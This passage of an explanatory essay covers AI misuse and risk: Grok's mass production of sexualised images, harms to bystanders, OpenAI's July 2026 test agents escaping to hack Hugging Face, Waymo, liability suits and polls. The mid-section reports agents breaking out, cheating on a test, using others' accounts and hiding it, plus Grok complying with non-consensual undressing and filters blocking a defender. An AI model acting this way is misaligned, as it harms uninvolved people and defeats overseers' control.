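A far larger case of misuse happened outside the laboratory. It took users little effort, but the harm was not minor. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. In late 2025, anyone on X could reply to another person's photograph and tell Grok's public account to alter it. The new picture then appeared in public. Users increasingly asked for women in bikinis, and on December 31 Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in one. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted 311,762 images from Grok's account in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after it.

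To estimate how many were sexualised, Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether the picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which campaigns against online abuse, classed 12,995 of a random sample of 20,000 images from 11 days as sexualised, including images of men and children. It scaled this up to about three million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

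CCDH also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of 23,338. Because the count is so small, sampling error alone means the true total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

CCDH's definition of sexualised images included people in underwear or swimwear. As Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* points out, the group did not examine the requests or original photographs, or determine whether anyone had consented. Three million is therefore an estimate of sexualised pictures, and the number made without consent is unknown, though probably large. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) found that 95% of 50,000 posts calling on Grok were replies, nearly all of them to somebody else's post. This is only indirect evidence that many pictures were made without consent, because many of the posts asked ordinary questions.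 But Bouchaud also describes men replying to teenage girls' pictures of themselves with requests to undress them, and Grok complying.

On January 3 Musk said anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On January 8 X began allowing only paying users to make images through the public Grok account, and the following week it said the account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that people in minimal attire appeared in around half of the sampled images at the turn of the year and in fewer than 10% by January 13–14.

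Those limits did not extend to Grok's own app and website. For Reuters' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times*, nine reporters gave the chatbot clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month.

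### Users or design

Musk's statement and xAI's terms of service both put the responsibility on users. That is partly fair, because somebody asked for every one of these pictures. The demand is also older than Grok's editing button. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the message board 4chan, identified 16,876 requests for AI-made nudes, about three-quarters of which targeted people who were not celebrities. Closing one source doesn't end the demand. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) found that posts on 4chan's board for adult requests rose after the US House of Representatives passed a law against such images and a major deepfake site shut down. Some of the increase may have come from people who had lost their usual site.

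The fourteenfold increase in nine days happened because the tool became easy to use and its owner made a joke of it in front of a huge audience, not because people's character changed. On 4chan, someone who wants a picture has to find a person willing to make it, and fewer than a quarter of requests got a matching response. Grok removed that obstacle, much as the machines did in the die game, and users could get pictures with plain requests, without having to trick it.

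The best evidence about design comes from the Reuters test, because the reporters gave the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, all of which refused every time. The fall on X in January is weaker evidence because, although filters probably caused much of it, the paywall had also changed who was asking, and the craze may have been fading anyway. Rivals' safeguards also fail sometimes. International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* describes a later test in which Gemini rejected one request but eventually produced a degrading picture of a celebrity.

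A platform could easily have stopped many of the requests by blocking common phrases, without much inconvenience to anyone else. The Centre for Information Resilience, a research group, collected about 1,600 abusive requests from a single hour on January 7. More than half used similar or repeated wording, according to its report *Grok'd*.

Blaming a company for abusive images does not make its users less responsible. Someone who asks an AI to undress a stranger in a picture has done something wrong even if the AI refuses. The abusive requests arose from what users wanted, but the AI's design is most of the reason they led to millions of pictures.

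European law now takes a similar approach. Since December 2, 2026, the European Union (EU) has banned AI systems that generate sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reports that the ban covers systems built for that purpose and systems sold without reasonable safety measures to prevent it. A company can therefore break the law by selling a general chatbot without such measures, even if it never meant the chatbot to make these images. The ban also applies to deployers, the Act's term for those who use an AI system. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

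Enforcement of the EU's ban on sexualized deepfakes has started slowly. On the day the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible, according to research cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, and Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed a regulator. Vergnolle (2026) asks in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* whether Europe needed another rule or should have enforced the ones it had.

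### Abuse as a share of use

Three million pictures can't show that people in general are unable to handle AI unless we also know how many people made them and how many could have. Studies of everyday use find mostly ordinary tasks. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that three everyday topics account for nearly 80% of conversations. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives the shares as about 29% for practical guidance, 24% for seeking information and 24% for writing. Tutoring makes up roughly a tenth of all messages.

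The sample was about 1.1 million conversations, and software sorted them so that no researcher had to read anyone's messages. This is better evidence than forum posts, because people post about what they find interesting. The newsletter forklightning cites a *Harvard Business Review* article that used forum posts to rank therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI. In the sampled conversations, self-expression was a small category. News reports of abuse have the same weakness as forum posts, because journalists don't report ordinary uses such as asking for a recipe.

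However, the study sorted messages by topic, which reveals little about intent. A forged reference letter or a dishonest insurance claim would count as writing. The instructions to cheat in the die game, a quarter of the total, might have looked ordinary in these statistics. If even one message in 10,000 were abusive, a hypothetical rate, that would be 250,000 of the 2.5 billion sent each day.

Grok's three million sexualised images came from at most three million accounts. Bouchaud found that 20,000 images came from 8,500 users, or about 2.4 each, and at that rate the number of accounts would be nearer 1.3 million. AI Forensics puts X's users at more than 500 million, which suggests that roughly 0.3% to 0.6% of them made such an image, and perhaps fewer, because the most active accounts made many.

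But most of X's 500 million users probably never asked Grok for a picture. About half or more of the images people did request were sexualised, so the share of abusers among those who used the feature could have been very high. The low percentage measures how many of X's users took part, but it is a poor guide to how many would if the tool were easily available to them and their friends were all trying it.

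X could replace these guesses with real numbers, since it can see how many accounts asked for such pictures, how many asked again and how many stopped when Grok refused. AI Forensics notes that X's published risk assessments list generative AI as a significant source of risk but do not explicitly mention Grok.

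## How AI run by others harms people who never chose it

The women whose photographs Grok altered were bystanders, each harmed because a stranger asked for a picture. AI can also harm bystanders when nobody asks for anything bad. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofit groups list cases in which AI agents tried to hack a university library in New Mexico, got into an Australian government health database and sent the Philadelphia police a false report, though none of these institutions had agreed to be involved.

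### How the risk moves to outsiders

In such cases, a company usually runs an AI system because it expects to gain money or knowledge about its product. The system can affect other people's property, so they bear part of the risk. They can't refuse, because nobody asks them and most don't know the system exists. When something goes wrong, they see the damage but not where it came from. A town can at least vote on a data centre, but the Philadelphia police had no say in whether an AI model could send them tips.

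Economists use the word externality for harm that an activity does to people who had no say in it. Factory smoke is the textbook example, because the owner pays for coal and wages but not for the damage to the neighbours' health.

In this invented example, a firm can test a new AI agent quickly and earn $10 million, or test it carefully and earn $8 million. The chance that the agent breaks into other companies' systems is 5% after the quick test and 1% after the careful one. A break-in costs the firm $10 million and outsiders $300 million.

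| | Quick test | Careful test |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's earnings | $10m | $8m |
| Firm's expected loss from a break-in | $0.5m | $0.1m |
| Firm's expected result | $9.5m | $7.9m |
| Outsiders' expected loss | $15m | $3m |
| Expected result for everyone together | −$5.5m | +$4.9m |

The firm does best with the quick test, which leaves everyone together $5.5 million worse off. This can happen even if nobody at the firm is malicious or miscalculates. The quick test is worth $1.6 million more to the firm than the careful test but adds $12 million to outsiders' expected losses, so the firm would switch to the careful test if it expected to pay more than about 13% of those losses.

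### When it is wrong to impose a risk

Suppose the quick test earned the firm $30 million, so that it no longer wasted money. Everyone together would come out ahead, but the outsiders would still stand to lose $15 million so that somebody else could gain. Many people would call that wrong.

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to have others expose you to risks to your health or property. If this right were absolute, ordinary life would be impossible, because every driver puts pedestrians in some danger and can't ask them all for permission. Hansson therefore allows exceptions when the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Ordinary driving roughly qualifies, because you and I put each other at risk with our cars and both of us can get to work.

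Hansson and his colleague Hélène Hermansson later suggested asking who bears a risk, who benefits from it and who decides on it. A mountaineer does all three, so hardly anyone objects to mountaineering. In the quick test, the firm benefits and decides, while the outsiders only bear the risk.

For a risk to pass Hansson's test, outsiders should gain something from that particular risk, not just from AI in general. Nearly every industry does the public some good, so almost any risk would pass if general benefits were enough. An AI company might argue that better AI will bring outsiders medicines and cheaper services, but they would get the same medicines from a firm that tested carefully, perhaps a little later. That delay could matter to someone who is ill, and it is the most honest argument for the quick test, but somebody other than the firm should probably weigh it.

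### Who answers for what a machine does

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create harms for which nobody is responsible. We normally blame people only for what they could foresee and control, but a machine that learns from experience may do things that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Blaming the machine itself achieves nothing. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007) and concluded that armies should not use them. If a company says its system surprised everyone, and nobody can answer for what the system does, that is likewise a reason to keep it switched off.

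The usual reply is that this gap in responsibility is smaller than it looks, because the people who design and deploy an AI system are responsible for putting something unpredictable where it could hurt others. Someone who knowingly lets a tiger loose in a street is responsible in the same way, even though he can't predict whom it will bite. California has written part of this reply into law. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that nonprofits cite a state law that bars developers from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

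That seems right about who should pay, though blame is harder to judge. Matthias's conditions of foresight and control fit how we blame people quite well, and a careful developer whose system does something truly novel may not deserve much blame. But a bystander with a wrecked computer system mostly needs someone to pay, and a court can order that without deciding how much blame anyone deserves.

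### OpenAI's test and Hugging Face

The July 2026 breakout is a good case for trying out these ideas because both OpenAI and Hugging Face published accounts of it. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off some of their usual safeguards to see the full extent of their abilities. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents reached the public internet on July 8 and broke into parts of Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. They were looking for the answers to the test. For that reason, Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), calls it cheating rather than going rogue.

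The losses were limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access to some internal datasets and to several credentials, the digital keys its services use. The company found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models its users download. OpenAI later added that the agents had downloaded four private collections of Hugging Face's code. On July 28, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had also used other people's accounts on four other services. The bystanders therefore included account holders who had no connection with the test.

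Hugging Face detected the break-in first, through its own AI-assisted monitoring, and told the public on July 16 without knowing whose agents had attacked it. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the break-in had affected its data. OpenAI's own alert came on July 19. On July 20, a week after the break-in had ended, OpenAI linked the alert to the break-in and told Hugging Face. It told the public on July 21. In its first announcement, OpenAI credited its security team with discovering the activity internally, which is true of the July 19 alert, but it did not say how late that alert came.

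OpenAI had earlier warnings too. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity from a run of the same test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5 they found that agents had taken over a piece of internal software. OpenAI took the software offline, made repairs and restarted its hacking tests on July 7. The next day, agents got out again by another route. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

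Some of the evidence supports Matthias. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told a Senate hearing that the agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating. A system that disguises what it is doing is hard to control. But people at OpenAI chose the test, removed the safeguards and carried on after the June alert. OpenAI later found that running the test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could make such break-ins over 100 times less likely. It had a sensible reason to switch them off, since the aim was to learn what the models could do at their worst. But that meant the test environment had to contain the models, and OpenAI had just seen it fail to do so.

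The agents happened to attack a company that was unusually well equipped to notice them. Hugging Face had its own AI to sort through more than 17,000 recorded events. But the safety filters on the leading commercial models it tried first could not tell a defender from an attacker and blocked its requests, so it had to use an open-weight model instead. A small business might never have noticed the attack. In *Advanced AI models went rogue and hacked startup in 'unprecedented incident'*, Henrys quotes the security executive Katie Moussouris, who said that AI laboratories and government testers lacked adequate ways to contain such systems or warn the people affected.

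OpenAI shut the test down and, on July 25, stopped all work on the unreleased model. Fifteen state attorneys general ordered it to preserve its records, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). On September 29 a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", Liu reports. Hugging Face chose to bargain, an option few bystanders have. Its chief executive asked for $100 million worth of computing power and a full record of what the models did, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026).

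### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a harder case, because bystanders probably gain from them. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 than comparable human drivers would have had (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). The company did the analysis itself, and the result depends heavily on which human drivers count as comparable. But the estimate of human drivers' crashes would have to be more than five times too high for there to be no difference.

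Whether the streets get safer also depends on which trips the taxis replace. A Waymo ride removes most of the risk if it replaces a human-driven one, but adds a little if it replaces a walk. By Waymo's figures, injury crashes fall as long as more than about 18% of its miles, including empty ones, replace miles a person would have driven, which is easy for a taxi company to achieve.

So a pedestrian in San Francisco is probably safer because of Waymo, though neither Waymo nor human drivers asked for her consent. A driverless car may well do better than a human-driven one on Hansson's test, since she bears less risk and loses nothing.

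Even so, a Waymo car may hit someone a human driver would have seen. Sparing other people doesn't make up for her injury, and she should be compensated however good the average is. The average also depends on which roads the cars used. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says that nobody crashed or got hurt. It had begun carrying the public on freeways only in late 2025, so most of its 270 million miles were probably on city streets and are weak evidence of how its cars handle a closed freeway at night. A software fault can also affect the whole fleet, while a tired human driver makes only one car dangerous. Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that one of the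 two problems had no fix yet.

The ban could also hurt bystanders. Waymo's cars seem to be safer than human drivers in cities, but nobody knows yet whether they are as much safer on freeways. If they are, sending their passengers back to human drivers will injure people who would otherwise have been fine.

A statistical benefit can justify allowing the cars without each person's consent, because no company could ask every pedestrian and a rule that required it to would also ban human drivers. But that doesn't mean Waymo should be the one to decide. Road users come closest to consenting as a group when a public authority can see the crash data and withdraw permission, as California did before anyone got hurt.

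Companies that build the strongest AI models can't make Waymo's argument yet. Waymo can compare its cars with the human drivers they replace, and the people its cars put at risk are the same people they make safer. OpenAI's test exposed Hugging Face to a new risk without removing an existing one.

### Making the company pay

A bystander's main remedy for harm is liability law, which decides when one party must compensate another. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing on rogue agents, described the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it." Under existing American law, a victim can sue for negligence by showing that the company failed to take reasonable care, or under product liability by showing that its product was defective. The law professor Paul Ohm told the hearing that Congress should also consider strict liability when AI agents kill or injure someone or damage critical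 infrastructure. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm however careful it was. Liu reports that Ohm also said criminal laws often require proof of human intent, which is hard to establish when autonomous systems are involved.

Strict liability would help bystanders a lot because they wouldn't have to prove carelessness, and the evidence of it is usually in the company's own records. The public knows about the June 27 alert only because OpenAI published it. Developers can fairly object that paying for every accident would also discourage useful products. But in the quick test example, discouraging the product is partly the purpose, since a product that can't cover the cost of the harm it causes isn't worth having.

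The same example shows that liability can work even when most victims never sue, since expecting to pay only 13% of their losses was enough to deter the firm. It works less well when each victim loses too little to bother with a lawyer. It stops working when the harm exceeds what the company is worth, because bankruptcy caps what victims can collect. A company worth $50 billion has no more to lose from a trillion-dollar disaster than from a $50 billion one. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund, Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

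### The suit to halt frontier AI

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on November 12, 2026. They want the court to act before a catastrophe, because compensation afterward would be worth little. They are asking for an immediate order that would stop the companies from building or deploying any AI more capable than their best current models. Nagle explains in *Just the Docs* that they also want the court to bar AI systems from directing AI research autonomously.

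Their single claim rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers much more than competition and allows courts to stop business practices that break other laws. The plaintiffs argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which means conduct that interferes with the health, safety or property of a whole community. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful, including building AI that improves itself and deploying systems that hack other people's computers. Much of their evidence comes from the companies' own leaders, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes very badly. The law provides for court orders and the return of money, but not damages, so a win would not compensate anyone for past harm.

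The companies will probably argue first that the nonprofits have no right to sue. Under this California law, private plaintiffs can sue only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar claim from a doctors' association in 2023, so the nonprofits have a reasonable chance on this point.

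Another likely defence is that elected politicians, not judges, should decide. MLex reports that OpenAI already used this defence in a 2025 case, arguing that courts may not rule on "general policy grievances" that depend on policy choices and value judgements. OpenAI also asked a federal court to dismiss a suit by a Hawaii resident who wanted its products kept out of the state until it added safety measures, according to midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025).

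The companies can also argue that a future catastrophe is speculation, and that an executive's guess about the whole industry proves nothing about the next model. The break-ins since July are a better basis for a court order because they have already happened, but they support a narrower order, such as the ban on unauthorised access that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology wants. The scope of the remedy looks like the weakest part of the case, because a judge would have to define "more capable" and enforce that definition at five companies while developers elsewhere carried on. Lawyers already doubted suits of this kind in September, according to Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*.

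Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* reports that Phil Aroneanu, who runs one of the nonprofits, wants the freeze to last until Americans "have a say and a stake" in the technology's future. That is almost exactly what bystanders complain they lack, but a judge's order would only give someone time to arrange it. On November 13, Bot Mutiny found no ruling and no court response from any of the companies.

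A lawsuit can affect a company before a court rules on it. Florida sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September it asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The judge had not decided by mid-November. But after Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until they had more safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The break-in at Hugging Face had also given OpenAI its own reasons to pause, so it is hard to know how much Florida's suit influenced the decision.

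## Whom the public trusts with AI, and what it fears

The nonprofits that sued five AI companies in November want Americans to have a say in the technology. Pollsters have already asked tens of thousands of Americans what they fear from AI and whom they trust with it. The answers are mostly gloomy, though how much so depends a good deal on the questions' wording.

### People who misuse AI and AI that acts alone

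YouGov surveyed 2,051 US adults for CBS News on September 16–18, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use the models to harm others, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Some respondents must have had both worries, since each had a majority. Misuse was the more common worry even though autonomous harm was in the news after OpenAI disclosed the escape of its models two months earlier.

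Anthropic (2026) reports on the first Anthropic Public Record, an online survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Respondents chose the harms that concerned them personally from a list of 20 and rated how worried they were. More of them worried about criminal use, surveillance and terrorism than about AI "going rogue". Only three harms worried more than half of them: job loss (64%), a dependence on AI that leaves people unable to think for themselves (56%) and misinformation (52%). Every harm on the list worried at least a quarter, so the share worried about AI going rogue was between 25% and 50%.

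A majority of respondents in the CBS poll had that fear. The events of the summer may have frightened people, but people may also express more worry when asked directly about one danger than when given a list of 20.

People can fear misuse of AI without distrusting ordinary people. Surveillance takes a network of cameras or a large store of personal data, so someone who fears it is probably thinking of a government or a company. The CBS question about people harming others with AI could cover a government minister as well as a lone hacker. More people fear misuse than autonomous harm, but this supports keeping AI away from the public less than it seems to.

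The most common fear is job loss, which usually involves neither misuse nor autonomous harm. An employer who replaces a worker with AI normally wants to save money, the AI works as intended, and the worker takes no part in the decision. Anthropic found that 70% of people who don't use AI worried about job loss, compared with 54% of those who use it at work every day. This may be because using AI makes people feel safer, or because people with safer jobs are more eager to use it.

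Some answers could reflect either kind of danger. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in which 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. A respondent might have been thinking of the hacker who attacked Deere or of OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face.

In the same poll, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives a lower figure from a Morning Consult survey of 1,048 adults on May 6, in which 20% agreed that AI companies' products pose a real risk of ending human civilisation. The people in May were responding to a list of 16 criticisms of AI companies, while those in October were rating the risk of extinction itself, so the two figures don't show whether the summer's break-ins made people more worried. Neither question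 measures how much the danger matters to people, since someone can think extinction unlikely and still care about it more than about a hacked bank.

### What happens without a middle answer

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent surveys and finds more negative than positive answers in all of them. The gap varies a lot, partly because only some of the surveys let people choose an answer in between.

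Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults on whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports whether people think AI does more harm than good. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20 and asked about AI's effect on society. The ABC poll asked whether AI is good or bad for society.

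| Poll in 2026 | Negative | Neither | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | 52% | 37% equally concerned and excited | 9% |
| Gallup | 39% | 52% equal harm and good | 9% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September (The Straits Times) | 39% | 50% unsure or no answer | 11% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October (The Pulse of NH) | 57% | Almost none | 42% |

The positive share is about four times as large in the ABC poll, which has no middle answer, as in Pew's. It is 33 points higher, while the negative share is only five points higher. The questions differ in other ways too, but this suggests that many people who choose the middle answer lean towards thinking AI is good when they have to pick a side. Reporting that only 9% of Americans like AI would therefore be misleading.

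Opinion about the speed of AI depends less on which answers a poll offers. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults on February 17–23, with a margin of error of 1.6 points, and 63% said AI was advancing too quickly. In late September, 64% told the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) that it was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, which 16% chose, and AP-NORC apparently did not. In the Pew poll, 19% thought the pace was about right, compared with 27% in the AP-NORC poll.

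### Companies and government

In the Anthropic Public Record, 15% of respondents said they trust AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed. State and local government got 19%, the federal government and international bodies 20% each, and independent experts 43%.

Anthropic commissioned this survey about its own industry, and YouGov collected the answers. An AI company has little to gain from exaggerating public distrust of AI companies, so Anthropic's interest is not a good reason to doubt the 15%. The 43% for experts needs more caution because "independent experts" is a flattering term that refers to nobody in particular, while everyone has had some experience of the federal government. Anthropic also proposes mandatory independent safety testing for the most advanced models, and public trust in independent experts supports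 that proposal. Even so, fewer than half of respondents trusted them.

In February, Pew Research Center asked people how much confidence they had in the US government to regulate the use of AI effectively, and in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. For the government, 41% said not too much and 26% said none, a total of 67%. For companies, 38% said not too much and 21% said none, a total of 59%. Only 5% had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in the government, and 8% had that much in companies.

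The government came out slightly ahead of companies in Anthropic's survey and behind them in Pew's. One likely reason is that Pew asked about "U.S. companies", which include banks and supermarkets that use AI, whereas Anthropic asked about AI companies. The surveys also asked about different tasks. Someone may think companies handle AI better than the government regulates it and still not want companies to make the decisions, so a rating of how well an institution does its job is a poor guide to whom people would put in charge.

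Since 2023, Gallup and Bentley University have asked people whether they trust businesses to use AI responsibly. The share answering "a lot" or "some" rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in May 2025, though only 3% of the 3,007 adults surveyed in 2025 said "a lot" (Gallup, 2025). Gallup took the rise as a sign of growing confidence, but the share fell to 27% in 2026. Among adults under 30, it fell from 30% to 20%, while the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

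Young adults grew up with digital technology, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain that fall. Yet the 6% of Americans who use AI daily both at work and at home are more trusting than average of every institution Anthropic asked about, including AI companies, and many of them are young. They are also disproportionately male, urban and college-educated, and nearly two-thirds say they take up new technology early. Their enthusiasm is probably part of the reason they use AI so much. If so, getting other people to use it more would not make those people equally trusting.

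In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, which addressed safety more directly, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to stop AI from seriously harming society, according to The Straits Times. In the same poll, 69% said they had followed the news that leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown. It is reasonable to worry that companies are doing too little without more oversight when they are asking for it themselves.

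### The parties changed places

Pew also asked its two confidence questions in August 2024, when Joe Biden was president. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) gives the share of each party with little or no confidence, counting people who lean towards a party as members.

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
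|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

The obvious explanation for the first row is that Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president. Many people asked about the government's ability to regulate AI are probably also judging the president. Their answers could reverse again after the next election even if no law or regulator changes.

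The second row is harder to explain, because elections don't decide who runs companies. The overall figure was 59% in both years, as a fall among Republicans offset a rise among Democrats. Some people may now associate the AI industry with Trump. Confidence in AI itself has followed the same pattern. Rutgers found in late 2024 that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans, and the overall figure had barely changed, at 46%.

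Neither party has won over the public on AI. In the AP-NORC poll of September 24–28, 23% trusted the Democrats to do a better job on it, 21% trusted the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). Nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Only about half of each party's supporters preferred their own party, the Los Angeles Times reports, and 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. A change of government would therefore probably shift many Republicans' and Democrats' trust in opposite directions again, and might do little to raise trust among the 39% who trusted neither party.

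### People trust themselves

In May, Morning Consult asked people who can be trusted to use AI responsibly. Laughlin reports the answers as net trust, the share who say someone can be trusted minus the share who say they cannot. Respondents gave themselves +16, family members +7 and friends +5. Every institution scored below zero. Healthcare providers got −1, schools −3, respondents' own employers −6, AI companies −14 and the federal government −28.

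With about 1,000 respondents, chance can shift a net score by five or six points. The scores for doctors and schools are therefore too close to zero to count as distrust, but the gap between people's trust in themselves and in the government is far too large to be due to chance.

On balance, people consider themselves fit to use AI, and one could read this as the public's reply to the immaturity argument. People know their own intentions, but they are poor judges of themselves. In a study published in 1981, the psychologist Ola Svenson asked American students to compare their driving with that of the others in their group, and 88% placed themselves in the safer half, so at least 38% of the group had to be wrong.

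The Morning Consult scores contain a weaker sign of the same bias. Nearly everybody is somebody's friend, so if people judged themselves and their friends by the same standard, the two scores should be about the same, but friends scored 11 points lower. Some of that gap may come from people saying they don't know how a friend uses AI, which pulls the net score towards zero. People's score for themselves, +16, is also not very high. If everyone had given a definite answer, it would mean that 42% said they themselves could not be trusted.

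Other surveys also found people more hopeful about AI's effect on themselves than on society. In the ABC poll, 50% thought AI was good for them personally and 42% thought it was good for society. Pew Research Center found that 23% expected AI to affect them positively over the next 20 years, while 16% expected it to affect society positively. Anthropic found that about a fifth of people who worried about dependence on AI would feel much disruption if it vanished tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who didn't worry. Most people who worry about dependence don't depend on AI themselves, so perhaps they are worried about the future or about other people.

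People who expect AI to be good for them but bad for society may be right, because AI could help most people with their daily tasks while damaging elections. In the Morning Consult survey, people expected AI to have a positive effect on daily life (+7) and a negative one on democracy and elections (−16).

These self-ratings are a poor test of the immaturity argument because people who behave badly may also rate themselves well. Many of those who turned the dial towards profit in the die game would probably say, and believe, that they use AI responsibly. Respondents might also take "responsibly" to mean checking a chatbot's facts before handing in an essay, which has little to do with harming anybody.

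Self-ratings are even less useful for detecting the rare person who wants to kill on a huge scale. If one person in 10 million wants this, a sample of 1,048 almost certainly includes none of them, and anyone planning an attack has a reason to lie.

Persson and Savulescu could use the ranking as evidence of human partiality, since people trust themselves most, then family, then friends, and the federal government least. But people also have good reasons to trust those close to them. You know your brother, you can argue with him, and he can't do much damage with a chatbot. A federal agency using AI can affect millions of people who have never met anyone who works there, so it can be sensible to distrust it more than your brother even if its staff have the same character as he does.

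The scores illustrate people's mild bias in their own favour, but do little to strengthen or weaken the immaturity argument. People's actions when they had the chance to misbehave, in research studies or with Grok, are better evidence of how they would use AI than their opinions of themselves.

### Americans and everyone else

In a 2025 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 31% of Americans said they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share among the 30 countries surveyed. The average was 54%. Japan (32%) and Hungary (33%) were almost as low, while Indonesia reached 76% and Singapore 81%. Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults from March 21 to April 4, and the results appear in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data about AI.

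The exact American figure depends on the question. In a Pew survey from the same spring, also in the Stanford HAI report, 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI *effectively* and 47% did not. That is 13 points more trust than in the other survey. About as many Americans (43%) trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively as trusted their own government, though few of them deal with the EU.

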